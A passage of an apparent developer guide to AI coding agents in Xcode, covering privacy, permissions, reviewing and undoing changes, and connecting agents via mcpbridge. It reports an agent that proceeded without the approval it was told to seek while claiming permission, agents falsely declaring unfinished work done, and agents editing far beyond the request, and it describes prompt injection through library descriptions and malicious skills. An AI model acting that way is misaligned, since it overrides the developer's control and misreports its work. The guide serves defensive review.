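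A program with Full Disk Access, a separate macOS permission, can get past these prompts. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple to Require More Explicit Action for Full Disk Access on Mac* that such a program can expose files, mail, messages and browsing history. On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that it would make this permission harder to grant, citing the dangers of AI agents. In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) agreed about the dangers but complained that the plan was vague and could hamper many ordinary Mac utilities. An agent doesn't need this access to work on an app, so developers can refuse it.

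### What goes to the model's provider

Limiting what an agent can read also limits what leaves the Mac, because Claude Agent and Codex normally send the conversation, including whatever the agent has read, to the provider's servers. A developer who asks for a new button may not realize that the agent has also opened a file containing an access key.

Apple's privacy promises for Swift Assist do not extend to most models in Xcode, because other companies run them. Apple's privacy notice, dated 3 February 2026, distinguishes these cases:

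| Product | Storage and training |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Xcode, without an account | OpenAI must not store requests or answers, unless the law requires it, and must not train on them |
| ChatGPT in Xcode, with an account | OpenAI may store requests, attachments and history and train on them, depending on the account's settings and OpenAI's policies |
| Claude and other chat models | The provider may store requests and project files and train on them, under its own policies |
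| Codex | OpenAI's terms for Codex apply, and none of the special limits for ChatGPT in Xcode do |
| Claude Agent and other agents | The terms and privacy policy of that agent apply |

Developers who use ChatGPT without an account for the privacy lose that protection if they switch to Codex. This difference is the easiest to miss because both products come from OpenAI and appear in the same settings window.

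A provider that "may train" on data will not necessarily do so. Companies often have different rules for personal plans, business plans and API keys, and personal accounts may have a setting for training. Developers should check the rules for the account they use in Xcode. Apple links to each agent's privacy policy and terms at the bottom of that agent's settings.

ChatGPT in Xcode also receives the Mac's time zone, country, language and device type, and the feature in use. Apple hides the IP address from OpenAI but provides an approximate location. Apple collects limited data, such as the number of requests and their approximate size. Xcode keeps the conversation history on the Mac, where the developer can delete it. This presumably doesn't delete any copy on the provider's servers.

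Running a model on the developer's own Mac avoids sending code to a model provider. But an MCP server connected to an outside service, or a command with network access, can still send data off the machine.

### Turning the feature off in an organization

Xcode sends nothing to a model provider until someone enables a model. A company may not want to leave that choice to each developer, for example if a client's contract forbids sharing code.

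Such a company can turn off the coding assistant through mobile device management (MDM), which organizations use to control settings on their computers. The administrator sets the key `CodingAssistantAllowExternalIntegrations` to `false` in a configuration profile with the payload type `com.apple.dt.Xcode`. According to Apple's deployment guide, this requires macOS 26 or later and a supervised Mac, which gives the organization additional control.

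In *Xcode 26のIntelligenceを無効にする方法*, a Japanese developer reports trying this with a homemade profile, which turned off Intelligence in Xcode. The developer was concerned that employees might use the assistant with a personal account, or with none, and that providers would train on the company's code. According to Apple's notice, code sent to ChatGPT without an account isn't used for training, but the concern about personal accounts is reasonable.

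The key is either true or false, so it cannot allow Claude Agent while blocking Codex. It also does not affect agents that run outside Xcode. An employee can still open the same source files with Claude Code in the terminal, so an organization that wants to keep its code from model providers has to control those programs too.

### Instructions hidden in other text

A language model receives the developer's request, the project's files and its tool results as text in one conversation. Model developers train models to tell instructions from other material, but the models can still get this wrong. In a prompt injection, someone puts text in a file or web page that the agent then follows as an instruction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) mentions such hidden instructions as a risk for any agent that reads untrusted content.

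A developer might ask the agent to add a barcode-scanning library to Larder. The agent reads the library's description, which contains a sentence telling AI agents to change a security setting. The developer never sees the sentence, and the agent may present the change as part of the installation. The danger is greatest when the agent can also read private files and send data over the internet.

Apple's documentation search carries less of this risk than the open web because the text comes from Apple. The developer who emptied the permission list in Xcode 27 first removed the Gemini agent's tools for searching the web and fetching pages, which is sensible when a task does not need the web.

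Skills, plug-ins and MCP servers from strangers create a more direct risk. The agent is supposed to follow a skill, so a malicious one does not need to hide its instructions. It can also contain scripts. An MCP server is a program, so it could copy files or send data without manipulating the model. Before installing any of these, developers should read the instructions and find out who maintains them. If a plug-in contains both a skill and a server, they can install only the skill.

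These additions can also arrive with a project. Novichkov stored the connection to Xcode's MCP server in a file shared with the code, but Claude Code asks each developer to approve the server before using it. An `AGENTS.md` file needs no installation. The agents in Xu and Wu's experiment readily followed outdated files, so there is little reason to expect them to ignore a malicious one. It is safer to read this file before starting an agent in a stranger's project.

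### How often the agent should ask

Asking for approval before every action works only if the developer reads the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the requests contributed to the problem because they showed the command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

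Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review cannot fully make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

In the survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers. They may use agents more, but the survey does not establish a cause. Its participants came from social media, referrals and a paid survey service, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

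Attention to code can fade in the same way. In February, the developer Paul Haddad, quoted by Tsai, said he was reading the agent's code line by line in Xcode 26.3 but found it hard not to skim after a few minutes.

One alternative is to have a model review each action, but automated reviewers miss some actions that exceed what the user allowed, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Another is to set rules in advance, although a rule that suits one task may not suit the next.

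For most developers, it makes sense to allow harmless, frequent actions so that the remaining requests are rare enough to read. For Larder, the division might look like this:

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List or search the project's files | Allow | Changes nothing, and Xcode's own tools can already do it |
| Run the project's formatting script | Allow after reading the script | Frequent, and easy to reverse |
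| Install a package | Ask each time | Brings in a stranger's code |
| Delete files outside the project | Ask each time | May be impossible to reverse |
| Upload or publish anything | Ask each time | The developer cannot take the data back |

General-purpose commands such as `python3` and `bash` should stay off the allowed list. They run whatever script the agent gives them, so allowing one can permit almost every action in the table.

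## Checking and undoing the agent's changes

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do to a Mac, but they don't ensure its code is correct. In a summary of a Q&A session at its 2026 conference, Apple advises developers to review the output critically "rather than assuming working code is correct code."

The review works best in this order, with the quick checks before the slow ones:

| Step | What a good result shows | What it leaves unknown |
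|---|---|---|
| Commit before the request | The developer has a known state to compare with and return to | Whether that state was free of faults |
| Read the transcript | Which steps the agent took and which it skipped | Whether its summary matches the code |
| Read the changed lines | Each change belongs to the request | How the code behaves when it runs |
| Build | The code is consistent for one device type and one set of settings | Whether the feature does the right thing |
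| Run the tests | The tested cases give the results the tests expect | Untested cases, and whether the expected results are right |
| Look at previews | One screen looks right with the data supplied | Taps, animation, live data and other devices |
| Run the app on a device | Everything the developer tried works on that device | Everything else |

If the agent fixes something during the check, the developer should go back to the changed lines and continue from there, because a fix can break code that passed earlier.

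### Before the request

A commit is a saved snapshot of the project in Git. Developers can make one from Xcode's Integrate menu, which Apple added in Xcode 15, or with two Terminal commands:

```
git add -A
git commit -m "Before the weather forecast"
```

Without this commit, the developer's unfinished edits and the agent's edits end up in the same list of changes, so it is hard to undo one without the other.

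It also helps to run the tests at this point and write down the result. If two tests already fail, the agent did not break them. If the project has 212 tests before the request and 209 after, three have disappeared, which a report that all tests passed would not show.

### Reading what the agent did

The transcript is the quickest way to find out where the agent had trouble. Repeated attempts to fix the same error, a failed command or a sudden change of approach all indicate code worth checking closely. The transcript may end with suggestions for next steps, which sometimes describe work the agent left undone. In the forum thread *Xcode 26.4*, a developer says they also follow the agent's thinking during the task because it can "go off the rails" or enter a nearly endless loop.

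With a chat model, developers can turn off "Automatically apply code changes" and approve each proposed change before it enters the project. Agents have no such setting, according to Apple's guide, so outside plan mode developers review changes after the agent has made them.

Xcode 27 shows a comparison for each changed file in the artifacts pane, with a summary of the changes beside the filename. The list of files is worth checking before any code because it can reveal changes unrelated to the request, such as changes to the screen where users edit their favorites when the developer asked for a weather forecast.

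After that, it makes sense to read the changes in order of risk:

1. Settings and entitlements, where one line can affect every user. Raising the minimum iOS version, for example, cuts off people with older phones.
2. Deleted lines, because they may have handled a case the agent did not consider.
3. Changes to existing tests, which may have made them easier to pass.
4. New code.

Xcode marks changed lines with colored bars, but some developers have found the bars missing. In *Nasty problems in Xcode 26.2*, a developer lost them for a single file and could not get them back after a couple of hours, although Git had recorded the changes correctly. The developer behind *Xcode 27 Beta 1* reported that the agent's changes often lacked highlights and that artifacts did not always appear. Git gives a more dependable list:

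```
git add -A
git diff --staged --stat
git diff --staged
```

The first command matters because a plain `git diff` leaves out new files. It would have left out all three new files in Apple's weather demonstration. The second command lists each file with the number of changed lines, and the third shows the lines themselves. If the agent has made its own commits, the developer needs to compare the project with the commit from before the request instead.

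### Building, testing and running the app

The agent has usually built the project already, but perhaps only for an iPhone simulator. If the app also runs on the iPad or Mac, the developer should build those versions too. Xcode also has separate settings for debugging and release, and code can work under one and fail under the other. The developer should also check any new warnings, even when the build succeeds.

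The agent may have run only the tests for the code it changed, as the sample `AGENTS.md` for Larder told it to, so the developer should run the full suite at the end. Xcode can record the developer's taps in the app and turn them into a user interface test, a feature Apple improved in Xcode 26. These recorded tests are especially useful here because they do not depend on the agent's understanding of the feature. Xcode 27 adds a template for tests that open the app in every combination of orientation, language and appearance the app supports, according to Releasebot's *Xcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

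Apple's notes for the 27.3 beta list a fix for an error that could make the preview tool draw a different preview from the one the agent requested. The agent could then approve a picture of the wrong screen. Developers on the current version, 27.2, may still have the error, so they should open the picture themselves. The beta also adds details such as dark mode to the picture's filename, which makes it easier to tell what the agent checked.

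Running the app on a real phone takes the most time and finds faults that the other steps cannot. A simulator uses the Mac's processor and internet connection, so an app can seem fast there but be slow on an older iPhone. The developer should try the new feature, then one or two older features that share code with it.

### Reviewing the weather feature

The faults described here are invented, but an agent could easily introduce any of them in the seven-day forecast from Apple's demonstration, and the project would still build with most of them.

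The entitlement is the smallest change and should look like this:

```xml
<key>com.apple.developer.weatherkit</key>
<true/>
```

The app's registration with Apple must also have WeatherKit turned on. Otherwise the app can build for the simulator and still get no weather data. The developer should also check for unnecessary permissions. A request for the user's location would be a mistake, because the forecast is for the landmark, whose position the app already has.

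The next thing to check is what happens without a connection. Suppose the agent had written this function:

```swift
func loadForecast() async {
    forecast = try? await service.weather(
        for: location, including: .daily)
}
```

The keyword `try?` discards any error. The forecast appears when the connection is good, but without a connection `forecast` is empty and the screen is blank, with no message and no way to try again. The developer can find this problem by putting the phone in Airplane Mode and opening a landmark. It is also useful to turn the connection off while a forecast is loading, since that may leave a progress indicator spinning forever.

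Temperatures need a check in more than one region. Suppose the agent had written this code and a test for it:

```swift
func temperatureLabel(celsius: Double) -> String {
    "\(Int(celsius))°F"
}

@Test func labelsWarmDay() {
    #expect(temperatureLabel(celsius: 25) == "25°F")
}
```

The code compiles and the test passes, but 25 °C is 77 °F. The agent put the same wrong assumption into the function and the test. A developer can avoid this by working out the expected result independently and giving it to the agent, or by writing the test by hand. The developer can also check the tests by breaking the function on purpose, for example by making it always return "0°F". If a test still passes, it does not check the temperature.

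The better solution is to let Apple's formatting code choose the unit, so that a user in France sees 25 °C and a user in the United States sees 77 °F. Any words the agent added, such as "Feels like", also need translating if the app supports other languages.

The names of the days can also be wrong. When Monday begins at a landmark in Japan, it is still Sunday morning in California. If the app uses the phone's time zone to name the days, a user in California will see Monday's forecast under "Sunday". A developer won't see this error when testing only landmarks near home.

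To check accessibility, the developer should turn on VoiceOver and try to reach the forecast without looking at the screen. A weather symbol needs a description such as "light rain". In Apple's demonstration, tapping the current temperature opens the forecast, so VoiceOver should announce the temperature as a button. It may not do so if the agent attached a tap action to ordinary text. The largest text size can push a seven-day forecast off the screen. Text on Liquid Glass needs to be readable over both a snowy mountain and a dark forest.

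Compilers and tests won't check the last requirement. Apple requires apps that show WeatherKit data to display the Apple Weather mark and a link to the data sources. WeatherKit supplies both, but an app works without them. An agent will add them only if it finds the rule or the developer includes it in the request. Otherwise, the developer may learn of the rule from Apple's reviewers after submitting the app.

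### Ways to undo changes

Developers can undo an agent's work in four ways:

| Method | Best use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Undo Changes button | Rejecting the response to a request | Does not separate good changes from bad ones |
| History slider | Going back one or more requests | Needs a Git repository |
| Asking the agent | Removing one part and keeping another | Uses tokens and may be incomplete |
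| Git | Returning to any earlier commit | Needs a commit, and can discard the developer's own edits |

The Undo Changes button is in the message field, where the developer types requests. History takes a few more steps:

1. Select the conversation in the sidebar.
2. Click the More button above the transcript and choose History. Xcode lists the requests in order, with a slider beside them.
3. Move the slider up to remove the changes from the latest request, and further up to remove earlier ones. The artifacts pane shows the changes at each position.
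4. Click Restore to update the project's files, or Cancel to leave them alone.

Xcode keeps the removed edits, so the developer can move the slider down later to bring them back. If the project has no Git repository, clicking History shows a Create Repository button. Creating the repository when starting the project is better, because one created after a bad change won't contain the code from before that change.

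Apple's guide does not explain how the slider treats edits the developer typed between requests, or edits to the same file from another conversation. Committing such edits before using the slider removes the risk of losing them.

Git offers the most control. These commands cover the common cases:

```
# Return one file to the last commit
git restore --staged --worktree Landmarks/ForecastView.swift

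# Return the whole project to the last commit
git add -A
git reset --hard

# Reverse one earlier commit but keep the later ones
git revert 4f2a91c
```

The `reset` command discards all uncommitted work, including the developer's own, and that work is hard to recover. The `revert` command is safer because it adds a commit that undoes the earlier one.

None of these methods can reverse everything an agent does. Git does not track files on the project's ignore list, which often include those with access keys. Git and the slider also cannot undo an upload or restore a file that a command deleted elsewhere on the Mac.

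### The request for an undo button

At Apple's *Coding Intelligence for Beginners Group Lab* in June 2026, one of the most popular questions came from a developer named Tammy Santana, who wrote that an agent might edit ten files and leave no way to undo the changes except Git, which many beginners do not know how to use. Santana wanted one button to reverse everything the agent had done.

Apple's engineers first suggested asking the agent to return to the previous state, which they said it usually does well because it has the whole conversation. One of them then said Apple had already built the requested feature, and described the History slider. Another conceded that Santana had a point, since History also depends on Git. The panel advised using Git for every project, even when working alone. Xcode selects the Git option by default for new projects.

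The slider addresses most of the complaint, because the developer needs a repository but does not have to learn Git commands. It resembles the step-by-step undo that Apple already offered in Xcode 26.

Asking the agent to undo its changes is a weaker option. The developer in *Xcode 27 Beta 1* complained that this was "painful, slow, and expensive" and said Xcode should simply undo the changes itself. If the conversation holds 100,000 tokens and the agent takes ten steps to undo its work, the harness sends a million tokens in total. At the cached price assumed earlier, this costs $0.50, while the slider costs nothing. The agent also has to reconstruct the old code, and it may leave something behind, such as an entitlement or an unused file.

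Nobody on the panel mentioned the Undo Changes button, which Apple's guide now describes. Either Apple added it after the first beta or the panel missed it. The current version has the button Santana requested, at least for the changes that follow a single request.

### Failures in the agent's work

Gui Rambo found that agents in Xcode 26.3 sometimes used terminal commands instead of Xcode's tools. The signs are commands such as `cat` or `ls` in the transcript, frequent requests for approval, and new files on disk that Xcode leaves out of the build. Projects with buildable folders, an option since Xcode 16, avoid the missing-file problem because Xcode includes whatever is in the folder. Telling the agent to use Xcode's tools usually works, and a line in `AGENTS.md` saves repeating the instruction.

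Apple has tried to prevent this. By the first beta of Xcode 27, it was instructing Gemini to avoid exploring a project with commands like `ls` and `find`, because the developer might have to approve each one. The agent's log in *Xcode 27 Beta 1* still shows it trying to read files directly, recognizing this as a mistake and then failing to reach Xcode's tools. That developer had removed the agent's permissions beforehand, so this was not a normal setup.

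Agents can also change far more than the developer asked for. When 26.3 came out, Steve Troughton-Smith, quoted by Tsai, wrote that Codex would work for half an hour, "touching and changing every file." He found this fun for new projects but would not use it on his existing apps. If the list of changed files is long, the developer can undo the changes and send a narrower request that names the files the agent may edit. No update can fully fix this, because it depends on the model and the request. Plan mode and the clarifying questions that 9to5Mac reported in version 26.5 both help.

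A more worrying report concerns version 26.4. The developer in the *Xcode 26.4* thread had told the agent to ask for approval before proceeding, but it went ahead anyway and wrote in its visible thinking that it had permission. The developer reported this to Apple, but it is unclear whether Apple has found a cause. The model may not follow an instruction in a request, so anything that needs approval should stay off the list of allowed commands.

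In February, Christian Tietze found that if a developer typed in a file while it changed on disk, Xcode 26.3 displayed two alerts that blocked each other, then froze. Tietze wrote that Xcode "still" could not handle this, so the fault was older than the agents. Agents make it more likely because they change files while the developer is working. The safest approach is to save everything before sending a request and avoid editing files the agent may change. Version 26.4 fixed a related problem with editor tabs when Git removes and restores a file, but there is no clear evidence that Apple has fixed the freeze.

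Several other faults can interrupt a task or mislead someone reviewing it. Most come from Apple's forum or its release notes:

| Fault | Version | What to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing Codex from the menu erases a request the developer has typed | 26.3 | Choose the agent first, and write long requests in another program | Unclear |
| Xcode freezes when an agent asks a question | Before 26.6 | Update Xcode | Fixed in 26.6 |
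| Xcode crashes when the developer closes a window during an agent's turn | Before 26.6 | Update Xcode | Fixed in 26.6 |
| Approving a plan while the agent is still writing starts a second turn | First beta of 27 | Wait for the agent to finish | Unclear |
| Accepting a chat model's proposal does not change the code | Reported in August 2026 | Check the file after accepting | Unclear |
| Xcode crashes when Claude asks permission to run a command | 27.0 | Commit often, and allow harmless commands in advance | Developers were still discussing it in November |

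The developer who reported the crash in 27.0 said that each restart used a lot of tokens. Allowing commands in advance might prevent the crash by avoiding the permission request, but nobody has confirmed that it works. After any crash, developers should check the changed files before continuing, because the agent may have stopped halfway through an edit.

### Mistakes that beginners miss

At the June session, an Apple engineer said that the subtlest of the mistakes beginners would find hard to catch is the agent misunderstanding the developer's assumptions. For example, a developer working on Larder might ask for a button to "clear the shopping list", meaning that it should untick every item, but the agent might delete the items instead. The button would work and the tests would pass, so the developer might only find out when a user complains. The engineers suggested having the agent write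 down its assumptions before it starts, so that the developer has something short to check.

The agent may also build the right feature with code that is hard to maintain. A beginner is unlikely to notice this in the code, but can test for it by asking for a small follow-up change. If adding the chance of rain to the forecast requires changes in six files, the code is probably poorly structured. Missing context causes similar problems. An agent that doesn't find the app's existing function for formatting dates may write a second one, and the two will eventually format dates differently.

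The engineer was most nervous about what he called cheating, when the agent quietly declares unfinished work good enough. One example is the excuse, mentioned earlier, that a test fails only because of a debug setting. The developer can check this by running the test with the release settings, and if it still fails, the excuse was false.

Apple's engineers recommended tests and strong types because both give the agent corrections before the developer sees the work. A strong type indicates to the compiler what a value means. The faulty temperature function accepted a plain number, which could have been in any unit. If it had accepted Apple's `Measurement` type, the value would have included its unit, and the agent would have had less opportunity to confuse Celsius with Fahrenheit.

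### When reviewers start to skim

All of this depends on the developer paying attention. Paul Haddad had caught himself skimming, and he worried that 26.3 made it too easy to trust generated code. He was otherwise impressed by the agents, and he was working on a test project, where mistakes matter less.

Apple's weather demonstration supports him. The agent wrote 400 lines in minutes, but reading them would take 40 minutes at ten lines a minute, a fairly quick pace for unfamiliar code. The imbalance is also growing. In June, an Apple engineer said that agents could work alone for an hour or an hour and a half, compared with about half an hour when Apple began adding them to Xcode.

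Direct evidence on how many faults people miss in generated code is harder to find. The survey by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, fits Haddad's experience, but it relies on developers' self-reports and concerns approvals more than code, so it cannot measure how many errors get through.

Apple advises developers to review all changes, which is sensible but does not help them stay attentive through a long review. Smaller requests probably help most. The weather feature could have been split into three requests, for fetching the data, showing the current weather and showing the forecast, with a review and a commit after each. A developer who still has too much to read should start with the code that could do the most harm, such as anything that deletes data, handles payments or changes permissions.

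After a big change, one of Apple's engineers sometimes has the agent run a quiz show, with multiple-choice questions about how the new code fits together. When he gets one wrong, he knows which part he hasn't understood. Because the agent writes both the questions and the answers, the quiz can test whether a developer has read the code but not whether the code is right.

The panel recommended that experienced developers who are new to agents start with small tasks they already know how to do. They can then look for differences between the agent's code and what they would have written. Beginners cannot make this comparison, so they have to rely more on running the app and trying to make it fail.

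## Using Xcode's tools from an agent outside Xcode

Through mcpbridge, agents running elsewhere on the Mac can use the same tools as agents inside Xcode, while the developer types in a terminal or another editor.

### Choosing where the agent runs

The coding assistant in Xcode is the easiest place to start. The agent automatically gets Xcode's tools and Apple's instructions and guides, and the developer can read its changes beside the conversation and undo them with the History slider. Apple says agents can help throughout "the entire development life cycle" without the developer leaving Xcode.

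Terminal agents such as Claude Code and Codex update on their own schedule, whereas the copies in Xcode have often been some versions behind. They also use the settings, skills and MCP servers the developer already has for other work. In *Using Xcode 27’s localization skills over MCP*, the Mac developer Max Seelemann (2026) calls Xcode's interface, system prompt and harness inferior to Claude Code in the terminal. That is one developer's opinion, but another developer writes in *Feature Request*, a thread on Apple's forum, that many people now work mainly by talking to an agent in the terminal and rarely edit code in Xcode by hand.

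Terminal agents can also work without a conversation. Vaughan points to the command `codex exec`, which runs a task from a script, such as repairing failing tests overnight. Vaughan's comparison is a little unfair to the built-in agents, though, because Vaughan treats them as limited to Xcode's own tools, but developers can give them other MCP servers and plug-ins.

An editor such as Cursor is most useful when the app is only part of the project. Suppose Larder, the imaginary recipe app, also had an Android version and a server written in Python. An agent in Cursor could change all three in one conversation and use Xcode only for the iPhone app. Cursor's guide to the connection, *Xcode*, describes opening the project in both programs and working in Cursor while Xcode compiles, tests and draws previews in the background. This setup requires a paid Cursor plan.

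| Where the agent runs | Good reasons to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Xcode's coding assistant | Little setup, Apple's guidance, built-in undo | Older agent versions and fewer settings |
| Terminal | Newest versions, the developer's own configuration, scripts | The developer has to connect it and rely on Git to undo changes |
| Another editor | Work on several platforms at once | Two large programs open on the same project |

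Apple supports both using outside agents with Xcode and customizing the built-in ones. In the forum thread *How can I use private AI agents in Xcode 26.3?*, a developer who used private models with OpenCode, another terminal agent, asked how to use them with 26.3. A product manager replied with links to instructions for both.

Developers can use both agents. For example, they can plan a feature with Claude Agent in Xcode and give a long, dull job to Codex in the terminal, as long as the two don't edit the same files at the same time.

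### Getting Apple's guidance outside Xcode

An agent that connects from outside gets Xcode's tools but not all the instructions Apple gives the built-in agents. Seelemann found, for example, that the tools for reading and editing string catalogs require the agent to load Apple's `translation` skill first, but Xcode's MCP server doesn't provide that skill, and the usual command for exporting skills leaves it out.

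Telling the agent to ignore the requirement would work, but Seelemann advises against it because the agent would lose the skill's detailed instructions, which by October included 56 style guides for languages and their variants. A lesser-known command in Xcode 27 supplies all the skills as a plug-in:

```
claude --plugin-dir $(xcrun agent plugin path --plugin-format claude)
```

This starts Claude Code with Apple's skills and connects it to Xcode's tools. The command can also produce plug-ins for Codex and Gemini. It removes much of the advantage the built-in agents had from Apple's own knowledge, at least for developers who know about it.

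### Connecting an agent

Without the plug-in, the connection takes two steps. The developer first opens Xcode > Settings > Intelligence and, under Model Context Protocol, turns on "Allow external agents to use Xcode tools". Cursor's guide calls this switch "Xcode Tools".

The second step is to register mcpbridge with the agent. One Terminal command does this for Claude Code and another for Codex:

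```
claude mcp add --transport stdio xcode -- xcrun mcpbridge
codex mcp add xcode -- xcrun mcpbridge
```

The word `xcode` is only a label, and everything after the two dashes is the command that the agent will run. `claude mcp list` or `codex mcp list` shows whether the registration worked. For Cursor, the developer adds the same command to the file `~/.cursor/mcp.json`:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
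    "xcode-tools": {
      "command": "xcrun",
      "args": ["mcpbridge"]
    }
  }
}
```

The developer then opens the project in Xcode, starts the agent and approves the connection when Xcode asks.

*Using Xcode MCP with Claude Code* (2026) calls the setup straightforward and says Apple's server "changed the game", although getting everything to run smoothly took some learning.

### What mcpbridge does

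The agent and Xcode are separate programs that communicate in different ways. An MCP client such as Claude Code can start another program and exchange lines of text with it through standard input and output, or stdio. Xcode uses XPC, Apple's system for communication between programs on the same device. mcpbridge translates between the two:

1. The agent runs `xcrun mcpbridge`. The small program `xcrun` finds the copy of mcpbridge that belongs to the selected Xcode.
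2. The agent and the bridge agree on a version of MCP, a step called the handshake.
3. The agent asks for the list of tools, and the bridge returns whatever list the running Xcode supplies.
4. When the model chooses a tool, the agent writes a message to the bridge, which passes it to Xcode through XPC.
5. Xcode does the work and sends the result back the same way.

The bridge has no compiler or tools of its own, so it needs a running Xcode in version 26.3. The available tools change when the developer updates Xcode, even if the agent stays the same.

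The developer who has asked for a favorites button in Larder never sees the messages, but they are simple. The agent first has to find out which projects are open:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "XcodeListWindows", "arguments": {} }
}
```

MCP messages use the JSON-RPC format, and the number 7 lets the agent match the answer to the question. Xcode's answer contains a line for each window:

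```
* tabIdentifier: windowtab1, workspacePath: /Users/ana/Larder/Larder.xcodeproj
```

With this identifier, the agent can ask for a build:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "BuildProject",
    "arguments": { "tabIdentifier": "windowtab1" }
  }
}
```

The main part of the answer might look like this:

```json
{
  "buildResult": "The build failed",
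  "elapsedTime": 21.6,
  "errors": [{
    "classification": "error",
    "filePath": "Larder/RecipeView.swift",
    "lineNumber": 58,
    "message": "cannot find 'isFavourite' in scope"
  }]
}
```

The agent has written `isFavourite` where the project uses `isFavorite`. It corrects line 58 and sends the build request again with the same identifier.

Vaughan writes that the bridge connects to the project in the frontmost Xcode window, but the identifiers let an agent work on a project in a window behind it. If two copies of the same project are open, perhaps for two versions of the app, the agent could choose the wrong one, so it helps to give the full path in the request.

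Agent instructions written for Xcode 26.3 may need updating for Xcode 27. Glama's *XcodeMCPWrapper*, a guide to an independent add-on for the bridge, lists 54 tools in the release version of Xcode 27.0, compared with 20 in 26.3. In the new list, `XcodeListWorkspaces` replaces `XcodeListWindows`, so an `AGENTS.md` file or script that uses the old name will direct the agent to a tool that no longer exists.

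### The missing field in the first release candidate

In the first release candidate of Xcode 26.3, Xcode's tool responses broke a rule of MCP, and some agents rejected them. If a program declares an output schema, which defines the exact form of a tool's results, MCP requires it to return results in that form in a field named `structuredContent`.

A developer using the official MCP software described the fault in *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structuredContent`*. Apple had declared that `XcodeListWindows` would return an object with a text field called `message`. What Xcode returned, slightly shortened, was this:

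```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "{\"message\":\"* tabIdentifier: windowtab1, ...\"}"
  }]
}
```

The window list is there, but only as text that happens to contain the promised object. The correct answer repeats it as actual data:

```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "{\"message\":\"* tabIdentifier: windowtab1, ...\"}"
  }],
  "structuredContent": {
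    "message": "* tabIdentifier: windowtab1, ..."
  }
}
```

A language model can read either version, but the client, the part of the agent's software that receives the message, may reject one. A lenient client passes the text to the model, while a strict one checks it against the declared form and reports an error because the required field is missing, so the model never gets the result. OpenSkillIndex's *axiom-xcode-mcp-setup* describes Cursor as a strict client. If Cursor rejects Xcode's responses, the guide recommends a wrapper, a small program that sits between Cursor and mcpbridge and adds the missing field.

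Apple appears to have fixed the general fault in the second release candidate. iClarified (2026) mentions fixes to "tool execution behavior" in that version, and the later complaint about test results concerned one missing list inside the structured data, not the whole field. Version 0.5.0 of the wrapper, which supports Xcode 27.0, still makes the repair, but that may only be a precaution.

The fault shows how an open standard can fail. Apple could have tested the tools with a lenient agent, seen every build succeed and still shipped tools that a stricter agent could not use. Developers of other MCP servers can catch such faults by testing with at least one strict client. Apple could also have avoided the error by leaving out the output schema, since the rule applies only to tools that declare one.

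### When the connection fails

Most other failures have simple causes:

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `unable to find utility "mcpbridge"` | The Mac is using Apple's Command Line Tools instead of the full Xcode | Select Xcode with the commands below |
| The agent connects but has no tools | The setting for external agents is off | Turn it on and reconnect |
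| The agent lists the tools but cannot use them | Nobody has approved the agent or the folder | Approve the request, then reconnect |
| The agent cannot find a project | Xcode is closed, or has only an empty window open | Open the project in Xcode |
| A build times out | The project is large and Xcode is still building | Check the progress in Xcode before trying again |
| The build uses the wrong SDK | Several versions of Xcode are installed | Set `DEVELOPER_DIR` |

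The Command Line Tools are a smaller package that many developers install before Xcode. They include compilers but not mcpbridge. These commands select the full program and complete its setup:

```
sudo xcode-select -s /Applications/Xcode.app/Contents/Developer
sudo xcodebuild -runFirstLaunch
xcrun --find mcpbridge
```

The last one should print a file path.

The third failure in the table is the most confusing because everything seems to work. Many editors show a green light beside a connected MCP server, but Glama warns that the light confirms only the handshake. Asking the agent to list the open projects is a better test because it uses a real tool and changes nothing.

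When a Mac has several versions of Xcode installed, different build methods can use different versions without producing an error. The developer Antoine van der Lee had to discard his first results from a speed comparison of build methods because one method had used a beta of Xcode 27.3 and the other had used 27.2. The compiler path in the build log shows which version a build used.

Developers can prevent the mix-up by specifying the path to the right copy of Xcode when they register the bridge. Novichkov did this to give the agent a beta of Xcode while keeping the stable version for everything else. In Claude Code's registration command, the option that sets the path goes before the label `xcode`. For a beta, it might be `-e DEVELOPER_DIR=/Applications/Xcode-beta.app/Contents/Developer`.

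Another option, `--scope project`, stores the registration in the project's `.mcp.json` file, so colleagues receive it too. If their copy of Xcode is in a different location, they will have to change the path.

If two copies of Xcode are running, the environment variable `MCP_XCODE_PID` can be set to the process ID of the one the bridge should use. This ID changes whenever Xcode restarts, so it is better to set the variable for a single session than permanently.

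The wrapper described above can also share one connection among several agents, which reduces the number of approval requests. But Xcode's request then names the Python program that runs the wrapper, not the agent behind it, so the developer has less information when deciding whether to allow it.

### Bringing an outside agent into Xcode

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) works in the opposite direction from MCP by letting developers use Xcode's coding assistant with an agent that Apple does not offer there. Apple added ACP in version 26.6, according to the release notes quoted in *Xcode 26.6* (2026), so it was not available in 26.3.

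| | MCP, through mcpbridge | ACP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer types | In the terminal or another editor | In Xcode's coding assistant |
| How the connection starts | The agent runs mcpbridge | Xcode runs the agent |
| What the messages carry | Tool calls and their results | The developer's requests and the agent's responses |
| First version of Xcode | 26.3 | 26.6 |

ACP is separate from the Xcode feature that asks for the developer's permission, and it reached the 26 series before Xcode 27 was finished. Some descriptions get this wrong. Vaughan, for example, presents ACP as new in Xcode 27 and as the system that controls which agents may connect.

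Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, can connect either way, and Devin's *Xcode* explains both. To add it to the coding assistant, the developer installs Devin's command-line program, signs in and then does the following:
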